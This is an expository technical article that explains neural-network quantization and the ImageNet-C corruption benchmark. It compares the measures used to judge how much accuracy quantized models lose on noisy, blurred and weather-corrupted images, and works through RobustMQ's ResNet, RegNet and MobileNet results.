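# How well quantized neural networks cope with noise, blur, weather and other natural image corruptions, compared with full-precision models

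## What quantization does to a network, and what ImageNet-C tests

Quantization stores a neural network's numbers and does its arithmetic with fewer bits, which makes the network smaller and less demanding to run. A network trained with 32-bit numbers may run on a phone with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Engineers usually judge a quantized network by how much accuracy it keeps on clean test photographs, often from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. But cameras on phones, cars and robots also produce pictures that are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed, and accuracy on clean photographs does not show how well the network will handle those. Researchers usually test this with ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

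### Weights, activations and bits

An image classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds an offset b, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The entries of W are the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every image. The numbers passed from layer to layer are the activations, which the network computes anew for each image. A clear photo and a foggy photo of the same street therefore go through the same weights but produce different activations.

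In a full-precision model, both weights and activations are floating-point numbers of 32 (sometimes 16) bits. Moving these numbers to and from memory and multiplying them takes most of the network's energy, which is a serious problem for drones and smart glasses. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, report that going from 32 bits to 8 divides the memory by 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by 16, since the computation needed for digital arithmetic can grow with the square of the number of bits. Integer arithmetic is also more efficient than floating-point arithmetic at the same bit width.

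The chip adds up the products in 32-bit registers, so that long sums do not overflow, and rounds the total back to 8 bits when it writes a layer's activations to memory. A deep network therefore rounds its activations many times, and each layer works on the previous layer's rounded output. Researchers often simulate this on ordinary graphics processors by inserting the rounding steps into floating-point code. This is easier than running the real hardware, but the results can differ if the simulation leaves out a step that the chip performs.

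Papers write the bit-widths in shorthand. W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations; W4 alone means that only the weights have lost precision.

### The quantizer and its two errors

The most common quantizer is uniform, meaning that its permitted values lie at equal distances from one another. It has a scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring values, and a bit-width b. For signed numbers it replaces x by

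x̂ = s · clip( round(x / s), −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 )

Quantization divides each value by the scale, rounds it to the nearest whole number, clips it to the range of whole numbers that b bits can hold, and multiplies it by the scale.

A 4-bit quantizer with a scale of 0.5 can store the sixteen integers from −8 to 7, which represent values from −4.0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. To quantize 1.3, it divides by 0.5 to get 2.6, rounds to 3, and multiplies back to get 1.5, which is a rounding error of 0.2. Dividing 5.0 by 0.5 gives 10, which is more than 7, so the quantizer clips it to 7 and returns 3.5, which is a clipping error of 1.5. Rounding error inside the range is never more than half a step, here 0.25, but clipping error keeps growing as values move further outside the range. For example, 9.0 would also become 3.5, an error of 5.5.

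The typical size of the rounding error follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the values fall evenly across each step, so that the error e is equally likely to be anything between −s/2 and s/2. Its probability density is then 1/s, and the average of its square is

(1/s) ∫ e² de, taken from −s/2 to s/2, = (1/s) · (s³/12) = s²/12

With s = 0.5, the mean squared error is about 0.021 and its square root is about 0.14. The assumption that rounding errors are evenly distributed is good when steps are small compared with the spread of the values, but only approximate at very low bit-widths, where many values may cluster around zero. The formula still explains why removing the last few bits increases the error so much. Over a fixed range, 8 bits provide 255 steps and 4 bits provide 15, so the 4-bit step is 17 times as wide and the mean squared rounding error is 289 times as large.

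A wider step extends the range and so reduces clipping, but it increases rounding error. Setting the range means trading one error against the other. The simplest rule uses the smallest and largest values that occur, which avoids clipping but lets a single outlier widen every step. Other rules accept some clipping in return for finer steps. Nagel and colleagues compared several rules on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, by quantizing the activations and leaving the weights at full precision. At 8 bits the rules performed almost equally, all within 0.2 points of the full-precision accuracy of 69.68 percent. At 4 bits, accuracy was 18.82 percent with the smallest-and-largest rule and 31.40 percent when the range was chosen to minimize the mean squared error. Adding a separate criterion for the final layer, where the order of the class scores matters, raised it to 59.07 percent. A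 published result for "a 4-bit network" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule set the range.

A common variant adds an integer offset, called the zero-point, so that the range doesn't have to be centred on zero. This suits ReLU outputs, which are never negative. Designers commonly keep the symmetric quantizer for weights, because an offset there too would add computation for every new input.

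### How engineers quantize a model

Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a trained model to lower precision without retraining it. At 8 bits, this barely reduces accuracy on clean images. With the PTQ procedure that Nagel and colleagues recommend, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.07 percent to 75.87 percent with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), and to 75.15 percent with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8). Lower bit-widths require more care, including in how weights are rounded. When Nagel and colleagues rounded every weight of ResNet-18 to its nearest 4-bit value, accuracy was 23.99 percent. It was 68.60 percent with AdaRound, which rounds each weight up or down so as to change the layers' outputs as little as possible.

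Quantization-aware training (QAT) puts the quantizer into the training loop, so that the weights adapt to the rounding. The rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, which would stop gradient-based training from updating the weights. The standard remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1 inside the quantizer's range and 0 outside it. QAT needs labelled data and much more computation than PTQ, and is worthwhile mainly at low bit-widths. With QAT, ResNet-18 reached 68.83 percent at W4A4, compared with 59.07 percent for the best range-setting rule with 4-bit activations and unchanged weights. QAT also makes comparisons with full-precision models harder to interpret. A PTQ model differs from its full-precision original only by the conversion, whereas a QAT model has usually had extra training too, so any change in its behaviour on corrupted images may come from either.

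Engineers must also decide whether to quantize the activations. Weight-only quantization shrinks the stored model and keeps the activations in floating point, which removes one source of error but gives up much of the saving in arithmetic. Both approaches appear in current work on corrupted images. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of vision models for robots, starts from PTQ at W4, while *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) includes models at W6A6. The second paper studies vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how they relate. Transformers tolerate moderate quantization fairly well but deteriorate quickly at lower bit widths. In *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026), four small transformers with the same architecture performed fairly well at 8 and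 6 bits, but using 4 bits throughout lowered their accuracy on clean images by between 11.9 and just over 17 points, depending on how they had been trained.

Quantization methods also differ in how many numbers share a scale. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for a whole weight matrix, while per-channel quantization gives each output channel its own. MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, scores 71.72 percent at full precision. When Nagel and colleagues converted it to 8 bits, it scored 70.65 percent with one scale per channel but only 0.12 percent with one scale per tensor, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Some channels in this network have far larger weights than others, and a step wide enough for the largest weights rounds the small ones to zero. Rescaling neighbouring layers so that their channels have similar weight ranges, along with a related adjustment to the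 offsets, raised the per-tensor accuracy to 70.92 percent. Activations normally use one scale per tensor, because separate scales for the input channels would prevent the chip from adding up the products as plain integers.

### Scales fixed in advance and scales computed for each image

The weights are known once training ends, so a converter can usually set their scales without any images. But to measure the range of the activations, it has to run images through the network. There are two ways to handle this.

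Static quantization fixes the activation scales in advance, through a step called calibration. The engineer runs a small set of sample images through the model, records the activation ranges and calculates the scales from them. Google's *Post-training quantization*, the documentation for its on-device software, suggests about 100 to 500 samples from the training or validation data. The quantized model stores the resulting scales as constants and uses them for all inputs, according to *Quantize ONNX Models*, the manual for ONNX Runtime, another widely used toolkit.

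Dynamic quantization instead computes the activation scales during each run from that run's activations. ONNX Runtime's documentation describes this as usually more accurate and somewhat slower, and recommends it for transformers, with static quantization for convolutional networks. AMD's *Quark for ONNX* recommends dynamic quantization where the distribution of activations is poorly known or varies a good deal in use, as it does for an outdoor camera. Google lists its dynamic option only for CPUs, while microcontrollers and its Edge TPU accelerator use fully integer models with calibrated ranges. The smallest devices are therefore the most likely to run with scales fixed in advance.

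Very little in a quantized model, then, responds to the picture in front of the camera:

| Part of the quantized model | What determines it | Does it change with each new image? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scales and rounded weights, plain PTQ | The trained weights | No |
| Rounding directions chosen by AdaRound | The weights and a few calibration images | No |
| Weights after QAT | The training images | No |
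| Static activation scales | The calibration images | No |
| Dynamic activation scales | The activations of the current run | Yes |

The errors, however, vary from image to image in every row. When activations are quantized, the numbers being rounded differ between images. In weight-only quantization, rounding changes the weight matrix by ΔW, so the layer's output changes by ΔW·x, where the input x depends on the image. Some PTQ methods estimate the average of this error from calibration images or from statistics stored in the network during training, then subtract it. This correction is accurate only to the extent that later images produce similar activations.

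Calibration images are usually clean. Static scales fix the activation ranges using those images, so a foggy or noisy picture is quantized with the same ranges even if the corruption has shifted its activations. The developers of AI Edge Quantizer, a conversion tool, warn in general terms that applying calibrated parameters to the activations of later inputs can reduce quality. Experiments are needed to measure how much quality is lost in bad weather or poor light.

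### What is in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet's validation photographs, damaged by a program in 15 ways at five levels of severity each, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich call these changes common corruptions and sort them into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light; the discrete arrival of light; bit errors |
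| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus; a frosted pane; a camera moving fast; a camera rushing towards its subject |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice crystals on a lens or window; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting conditions; small regions stretched or squeezed; an enlarged low-resolution picture; lossy file compression |

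YAMLE, a software package, includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, which specifies how strong the effects are. For Gaussian noise, the code scales the colour values to between 0 and 1, adds a separate random number to each, and clips the results to that range. The random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5. At severity 5, nearly one in five mid-grey values ends up at 0 or 1.

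To simulate fog, the program generates a random cloud pattern for each picture, adds it with a weight that rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5, and scales the sum back into the normal range. In a picture whose brightest value is 1, the original scene keeps 40 percent of its contrast at severity 1 and 25 percent at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks a picture 224 pixels wide to 134 pixels at severity 1, or 56 at severity 5, and enlarges it again. Noise adds fine detail that was not in the scene, fog reduces the scene's contrast, and pixelation removes real detail, so there is no reason to expect a quantized network to suffer equally from all three.

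Severity levels rank versions of a single corruption and are not comparable across corruptions. AlexNet, the 2012 network that the benchmark uses as its baseline, misclassifies 43.5 percent of the clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich report in an appendix that its error, averaged over the five severities, is 56.5 percent under changed brightness and 92.3 percent under impulse noise.

Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should train on ordinary images and keep these corruptions for the test, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. Four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are available for tuning, and some papers report on all 19. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer testing on the stored image files to regenerating the corruptions, so that everyone works with identical pictures, according to the project instructions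 reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*. This matters particularly for quantization, where the effect may be a point or less and differences between two random draws of noise could obscure it.

Three related benchmarks also appear often in the literature. CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption, at each of the five severities, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes. CIFAR-100-C does the same for a version with 100 classes. ImageNet-P uses short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which a picture changes very slightly through one of ten perturbations, such as tilting, brightening or added noise. It measures how often the predicted class changes within a sequence.

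Severity levels are not comparable between the large and small images. In YAMLE's settings for 32-pixel images, the heaviest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The heaviest JPEG compression uses a quality setting of 40, compared with 7 for the large images. For these two corruptions, severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C is therefore a milder test of a quantized network than severity 5 on ImageNet-C.

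### What the benchmark leaves out

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions that occur with roughly their real-world frequency. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change that an attacker can compute for a given model. ImageNet-C only approximates the definition of corruption robustness, since its summary score gives the 15 corruptions equal weight. Frosted-glass blur counts as much as JPEG compression, though JPEG compression is far more common in photographs. The average score is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will fail on a particular camera's pictures. Predicting that requires weighting the results for each corruption by how often the camera will encounter it.

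ImageNet-C also applies only one corruption to each image, apart from the light JPEG compression of all its files, whereas a photograph taken from a moving car at night may have noise, motion blur and heavy compression all at once. The corruptions are also synthetic. The program adds noise to finished photographs, but in a camera the noise is present before sharpening and compression.

Whether robustness to synthetic corruption predicts robustness to real corruption seems to depend on the type of corruption. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to synthetic blur is highly predictive of robustness to real blur, but also cites experiments that found no correlation between synthetic and natural corruptions. In the largest study of the question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*,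 Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and concluded that robustness to synthetic changes is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. Their natural changes, however, were newly collected test sets, neighbouring video frames, and photographs selected because an earlier network had misclassified them. The study is therefore good evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness, but it doesn't show whether a model that copes with synthetic fog will also cope with real fog.

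ImageNet-C was meant to test models on corruptions they had not seen in training, and it did so for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean pictures. But the huge image collections now gathered from the web already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*. Across the 58 models they evaluated, average accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60 percent, and scores levelled off among the better models. Their replacement benchmark uses stranger distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid geometric shapes. Studies of quantized models still use ImageNet-C, sometimes alongside newer corruption sets, as in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*.

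The objection matters less when comparing a full-precision model with its PTQ copy than when ranking models. The two share the same training history, so exposure to blur during training helps both, and the difference between them still reflects the conversion. That exposure may, however, make the difference smaller than it would be for a corruption absent from the training data.

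## How to measure the accuracy that quantization costs under corruption

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a full-precision ResNet-18 with a version that has 2-bit weights and activations. The 2-bit model came from DoReFa, a QAT method that clips activations to between 0 and 1 before rounding them. The full-precision model classified 71.06 percent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and the 2-bit model 62.31 percent. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities, they scored 32.78 and 23.30 percent. Depending on the measure used, quantization did much more harm on corrupted images than on clean ones, about the same harm, or less.

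### The measures and their reference points

Let A be a model's clean accuracy and A(c, s) its accuracy under corruption c at severity s. Mean corrupted accuracy is the plain average over the 15 corruptions and five severities:

C = (1/75) · Σ A(c, s)

It involves no reference model. For this pair, quantization lowers C by 9.48 points.

The relative drop compares a model with itself on clean images:

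relative drop = (A − C) / A

Under corruption, the full-precision model loses 53.87 percent of its clean accuracy and the 2-bit model loses 62.61 percent. Xiao and colleagues cite these figures as a sign that quantization can harm robustness.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the uncompressed model as the reference. It studies pruned networks, in which some weights are set to zero, and divides each one's accuracy on a corruption by the original network's accuracy on the same corruption. By the same calculation, the 2-bit ResNet-18 keeps 71 percent of the full-precision model's accuracy on corrupted images. This figure is hard to interpret alone because the 2-bit model also keeps only 88 percent of the full-precision model's accuracy on clean images.

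ImageNet-C's official score, the mean corruption error (mCE), uses error rates, E = 100 − A. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide them by AlexNet's, because some corruptions are much harder than others. For each corruption,

CE(c) = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s)

and mCE is the average of the 15 results, usually given as a percentage. A model with an mCE of 100 is as error-prone as AlexNet. Xiao and colleagues report plain averages instead, but their accuracies for each corruption, combined with AlexNet's published errors, give an mCE of 85.1 percent for the full-precision model and 97.4 percent for the 2-bit model.

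Relative mCE compares the rise in error with AlexNet's rise:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(c, s) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(c, s) − E_AlexNet,clean]

Averaged over the corruptions, this is 110.4 percent for the full-precision model and 112.6 percent for the 2-bit one. AlexNet's error rises by 13.0 points under changed brightness and by 48.8 under impulse noise, so dividing by AlexNet's rise makes each point that another model loses under brightness count almost four times as much as a point lost under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do for the mCE. Studies of quantization could use the full-precision original, which would give the 2-bit model an mCE of 114.6 percent.

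Flip probability applies to ImageNet-P's frame sequences, and it measures stability instead of correctness. For m sequences of n frames, it is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different predictions:

flip probability = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) ], with j running from 2 to n

The frames in noise sequences have no order in time, so each frame's prediction is compared with the prediction for the clean first frame. Xiao and colleagues found a mean flip probability of 9.8 percent for the full-precision model and 28.3 percent for the 2-bit model. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a flip rate, which is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's on the same perturbation. The mean flip rate is about 72 percent for the full-precision model and 272 percent for the 2-bit model. Flip probability does not measure accuracy, since a prediction may change from one wrong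 class to another or from wrong to right, and a model that gave every image the same label would never flip.

Excess loss compares the cost of quantization on corrupted images with its cost on clean ones. With F for the full-precision model and Q for the quantized one,

excess loss = (C_F − C_Q) − (A_F − A_Q)

The excess loss here is 9.48 − 8.75 = 0.73 points. Rearranging the terms gives (A_Q − C_Q) − (A_F − C_F), so excess loss is also the quantized model's drop (39.01 points) minus the full-precision model's drop (38.28 points).

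| Measure | Reference | Full precision | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corrupted accuracy | None | 32.78% | 23.30% |
| Relative drop | The model's own clean accuracy | 53.87% | 62.61% |
| mCE | AlexNet's error on each corruption | 85.1% | 97.4% |
| Relative mCE | The rise in AlexNet's error | 110.4% | 112.6% |
| Mean flip probability | None | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| Excess loss | The full-precision model, clean and corrupted | 0 | 0.73 points |

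### Three verdicts from four numbers

The relative drop supports the verdict "much worse under corruption" because the 2-bit model loses nearly nine percentage points more of its clean accuracy than the full-precision model does. Excess loss supports "about the same" because quantization lowers accuracy by 8.75 points on clean images and 9.48 on corrupted ones. The growth in errors supports "less affected" because quantization multiplies the error rate by 1.30 on clean images (from 28.94 to 37.69 percent) but by only 1.14 on corrupted ones (from 67.22 to 76.70 percent).

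The calculations are all correct, but they lead to different conclusions because each uses a different estimate of what a quantized model would score if corruption did it no extra harm. Each estimate can be worked out from the other three numbers and compared with the 23.30 percent that the model achieved.

| Rule for "no extra harm" | Expected corrupted accuracy | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|
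| Quantization removes the same share of accuracy on clean and corrupted images | 28.74% | −5.44 points |
| Quantization removes the same number of points | 24.03% | −0.73 points |
| Quantization multiplies errors by the same factor | 12.46% | +10.84 points |

The first and third rules are biased in opposite directions because corrupted accuracy starts lower than clean accuracy, and corrupted error starts higher. A loss of nine points is therefore a larger share of corrupted accuracy, but it increases corrupted error by a smaller factor. The full-precision model's corrupted error could grow by a factor of at most 1.49 before it reached 100 percent, whereas its clean error could grow by a factor of 3.46. A study that compares only error factors will therefore tend to find quantized models robust, and one that compares only relative drops will tend to find them fragile, even when the loss in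 points is the same on clean and corrupted images.

Excess loss avoids both distortions but can mislead at high severities. If a full-precision model scores only 5 percent on some corruption, quantization cannot lower its accuracy there by more than 5 points. If quantization lowers clean accuracy by 8.75 points, the excess loss on that corruption will be negative however badly the quantized model does. Averages that include very severe corruptions can therefore hide a real excess loss at milder ones, so excess loss is best reported at each severity as well as overall.

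### Why clean accuracy matters

A more accurate model usually does better on corrupted images too, so a higher score on them doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses less accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two invented models. The first scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent on a shifted one, and the second scores 90 and 76. The second does better on the shifted test but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE fell from 100 percent for AlexNet to 76.7 percent for ResNet-50, while relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0 percent. They concluded that the gains in corruption robustness came mostly from better accuracy in general.

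Quantization reverses the direction of this effect. A 2-bit network is less accurate on clean images, so a lower score on corrupted images is to be expected even if rounding has no particular interaction with noise or fog. Taori and colleagues' remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy on the shifted test beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the standard and shifted tests, and β is a baseline fitted to ordinary models. The baseline is a straight line when both accuracies are transformed with the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 for the average of several natural shifts, with a correlation of 0.99. Those values do not apply to ImageNet-C, which needs a separate fit.

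Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for seven ordinary networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50, are enough to fit a rough line that predicts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy. Each network's mean corrupted accuracy can be calculated from its corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates. With both accuracies on a logit scale, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.05 and an intercept of −1.74. For a network with 62.31 percent clean accuracy, it predicts about 22.9 percent under corruption, and the 2-bit ResNet-18 scored 23.30. For 71.06 percent, it predicts about 31.1, and the full-precision model scored 32.78. Some of the seven networks lie about three points off the line, so it is too imprecise to distinguish the robustness of these two models. But it shows that the 2-bit network's corrupted accuracy is typical for a network with its clean accuracy. This agrees with the small excess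 loss and is a reason not to treat the relative drop as evidence of special fragility.

Taori and colleagues warn that a change can raise effective robustness, ρ, while lowering accuracy on both tests, so a high ρ alone is not a reason to accept a model. They pair it with relative robustness, which is acc₂ after the change minus acc₂ before it. For the 2-bit model this is −9.48 points. The model may be no more fragile than other networks with similar clean accuracy, but it misclassifies many more corrupted images than the network it replaced.

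Later work has found limits to this idea. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that mislabelled data combined with nuisance features can break the trend, or reverse it so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse on the shifted test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) found that comparisons between models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, another large image collection, gave contradictory conclusions depending on which collection supplied the standard test. It proposes predicting shifted accuracy from several standard tests at once. Differences in training data matter little when comparing a quantized model with its original, since the two normally share their data, but they matter more when a study compares a quantized model with a full-precision model trained on a different collection.

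A third difficulty is that a line relating clean accuracy to corrupted accuracy, fitted across different architectures, is a poor guide to differences of a fraction of a percentage point, which is often the size of the effect at 8 bits. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on 50 ResNet-50 networks trained in the same way except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their clean accuracies correlated only weakly with their accuracies on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, and every 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation included zero, although clean accuracy varied so little among the networks that there was not much to correlate.

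### Matching the measure to the decision

For an engineer choosing which model to install, accuracy on the expected mix of images matters most, whether it comes from higher accuracy in general or from robustness to corruption in particular. If a small full-precision network and a 2-bit version of a larger one both fit the device, the engineer can directly compare their accuracy on corrupted images.

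Excess loss suits a different decision, whether clean tests are enough to judge a quantizer. An engineer who has accepted a loss of 8.75 points on clean photographs wants to know whether the loss will be larger in bad weather. Excess loss is also the natural measure of whether rounding and corruption interact, provided that neither model is close to chance accuracy. Corrupted accuracy alone cannot show this, because quantization often changes clean accuracy too.

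The relative drop helps in judging how much of an advertised score a model will keep in poor conditions. A buyer who sees only the clean figures should expect the full-precision ResNet-18 to keep about 46 percent of its score on ImageNet-C, and the 2-bit model about 37 percent. The error factor is useful when extra errors matter in proportion to existing ones. If staff check every misclassified picture, quantization adds 30 percent to their work on clean images and 14 percent on corrupted ones, although it causes slightly more extra mistakes per thousand pictures on the corrupted ones (95, against 87 or 88 on clean ones).

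The mCE is mainly useful for comparing a result with the many published ones. Flip probability matters for video and for machines that act on successive frames. By this measure the 2-bit ResNet-18 looks far worse than its accuracy suggests, with nearly three times as many changes of prediction. But flip probability has no clean-image counterpart to subtract, and Hendrycks and Dietterich did not define a relative version because they found no natural formula for one. A rise in flips therefore shows that a quantized model is less steady, but not how much of the unsteadiness comes with its lower accuracy.

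### Controls for a fair comparison

Even a well-chosen measure is misleading if the two models differ in more than precision. Both should come from the same checkpoint, the saved weights of one trained network. Xiao and colleagues quantized every version of an architecture from the same floating-point model. Published figures for another full-precision model with the same architecture are not a safe substitute. Hendrycks and Dietterich's full-precision ResNet-18 had a clean error of 30.2 percent and a relative mCE of 103.9 percent, whereas Xiao and colleagues' had a clean error of 28.94 percent and, by the calculation above, a relative mCE of 110.4 percent. This difference in relative mCE is three times as large as the difference between Xiao and colleagues' full-precision model and its 2-bit version.

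A test of QAT needs another control, a full-precision model fine-tuned with the same data, schedule and number of steps. In *RobustMQ*, the 8-bit DoReFa ResNet-18 scored 71.51 percent on clean images, against 71.06 for its full-precision original, but only 31.70 percent on corrupted images, against 32.78. Corruption therefore lowered its accuracy by 1.53 points more than the original's, an excess loss twice as large as at 2 bits. Because 8-bit rounding is much finer than 2-bit rounding, the extra training is a likely cause of at least part of this excess, perhaps because it fitted the network more closely to clean ImageNet images at the expense of others. Only a full-precision model with the same extra training could separate the effect of training from that of rounding, but *RobustMQ* compares every quantized model with the original checkpoint.

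The preprocessing must also match, including how the software resizes the pictures. When Xiao and colleagues switched the Pillow image library from bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, to nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one of them, the full-precision ResNet-18 lost 1.06 points on otherwise clean images and the 2-bit model lost 6.37. A mismatch like this could hide an excess loss of 0.73 points. File compression also affects accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that one ImageNet model scored 30.7 percent on severity-4 contrast when the program altered the pictures in memory, but 16.2 percent on the compressed version of the dataset. At severity 1 of both contrast and fog, a model trained with added noise did worse than the ordinary model on the pictures altered in memory but better on the compressed files.

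The test procedure can affect the results as much as the image files do. Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages recorded during training. In work by Matthias Bethge and others, replacing those averages with ones computed from the corrupted images reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 percent. If a study applies this adjustment to only one of the models it compares, the measured difference reflects the adjustment as well as the quantization.

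Several random seeds are needed because networks with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly on corrupted images. Among the 50 ResNet-50 networks described above, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 points on clean images but 2.4 points on pixelation at severity 5, compared with 0.8 for contrast and 0.3 for brightness. Two independently trained networks would therefore typically differ by several points on severe pixelation by chance. Comparing a model with its own PTQ copy removes much of this variation, but the result may still be specific to that training run. With QAT, the fine-tuning adds more randomness. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each setting. Xiao and colleagues give a single figure for each, so the smaller differences in their results could be due to chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025),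 a study of medical imaging, uses simulations to show that more evidence is needed to call one model better than another when results vary by seed.

Finally, a study should report every corruption, not only the few with the largest losses. For the 2-bit ResNet-18, the average excess loss is 2.9 points over pixelation, fog and contrast alone, but −2.5 over glass blur, elastic transformation and frost, which makes quantization look less harmful on corrupted images than on clean ones. Even the full average depends on the benchmark's design. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the choice of corruptions strongly affects the quality of a robustness estimate, and that robustness to some of them is correlated, so a benchmark can count the same weakness more than once. If a study publishes both models' clean accuracy and their accuracy on each corruption,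 readers can choose their own weights and recalculate any of the accuracy-based measures.

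## Networks trained at low precision

The 2-bit ResNet-18 in the previous section comes from *RobustMQ*, a broad early test of quantized networks on ImageNet-C that covered 48 training runs. Every network in the test went through quantization-aware training (QAT), so it had more training than its full-precision original. *RobustMQ* draws conclusions about bit width, but its tables suggest that the extra training matters too.

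### Forty-eight training runs

Xiao and colleagues started from one full-precision checkpoint of each of four networks. Two were ResNet-18 and its deeper relative ResNet-50. The others were compact designs for small devices: MobileNetV2 and RegNetX-600M, the latter a product of automated search. They quantized each network to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits with three QAT methods:

- DoReFa is the method described above, with a fixed clipping range for activations.
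- PACT treats the upper clipping limit as a parameter and adjusts it during training, along with the weights. It rounds weights as DoReFa does.
- LSQ, short for learned step size quantization, learns the distance between permitted values, for both weights and activations.

Twelve of the 48 runs did not converge, nine of them at 2 bits. The 2-bit PACT version of ResNet-18, for example, ended with 2.61 percent accuracy on clean images. The other three failures were DoReFa runs on MobileNetV2 at 4, 6 and 8 bits. Coarse rounding is unlikely to have caused these, because PACT and LSQ both converged on that network at the same bit-widths. Xiao and colleagues left the failed runs out of the robustness tests, so their 2-bit results cover only three networks, all ResNets.

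In the table, the first number in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is mean corrupted accuracy, both in percent.

| Network | Method | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DoReFa | 62.31 / 23.30 | 70.60 / 30.88 | 71.15 / 31.79 | 71.51 / 31.70 | 71.06 / 32.78 |
| | PACT | failed | 70.41 / 30.36 | 71.17 / 31.50 | 71.43 / 31.69 | |
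| | LSQ | 65.97 / 26.42 | 70.52 / 30.95 | 71.10 / 31.67 | 71.31 / 31.70 | |
| ResNet-50 | DoReFa | failed | 76.81 / 38.87 | 77.11 / 39.52 | 77.01 / 39.74 | 76.63 / 40.37 |
| | PACT | failed | 76.80 / 38.53 | 77.02 / 39.59 | 77.06 / 39.60 | |
| | LSQ | 69.83 / 29.64 | 76.99 / 39.48 | 77.36 / 40.04 | 77.54 / 40.06 | |
| RegNetX-600M | DoReFa | failed | 72.70 / 33.58 | 73.79 / 35.01 | 74.00 / 35.23 | 73.55 / 35.48 |
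| | PACT | failed | 72.16 / 32.17 | 73.80 / 34.66 | 74.05 / 35.31 | |
| | LSQ | failed | 72.54 / 33.42 | 73.64 / 34.72 | 73.77 / 34.97 | |
| MobileNetV2 | DoReFa | failed | failed | failed | failed | 72.62 / 33.19 |
| | PACT | failed | 70.41 / 29.70 | 72.52 / 32.05 | 72.70 / 32.40 | |
| | LSQ | failed | 70.32 / 29.92 | 72.05 / 31.72 | 72.40 / 32.06 | |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantized models are more vulnerable to natural corruptions than full-precision ones, and that robustness generally rises with bit-width, but with diminishing gains. They recommend training quantized models on corrupted images to compensate. Their raw accuracy results support both conclusions. All 36 quantized networks that converged were less accurate on corrupted images than their full-precision originals, and accuracy on those images usually rose with each increase in bit-width, most of all between 2 and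 4 bits.

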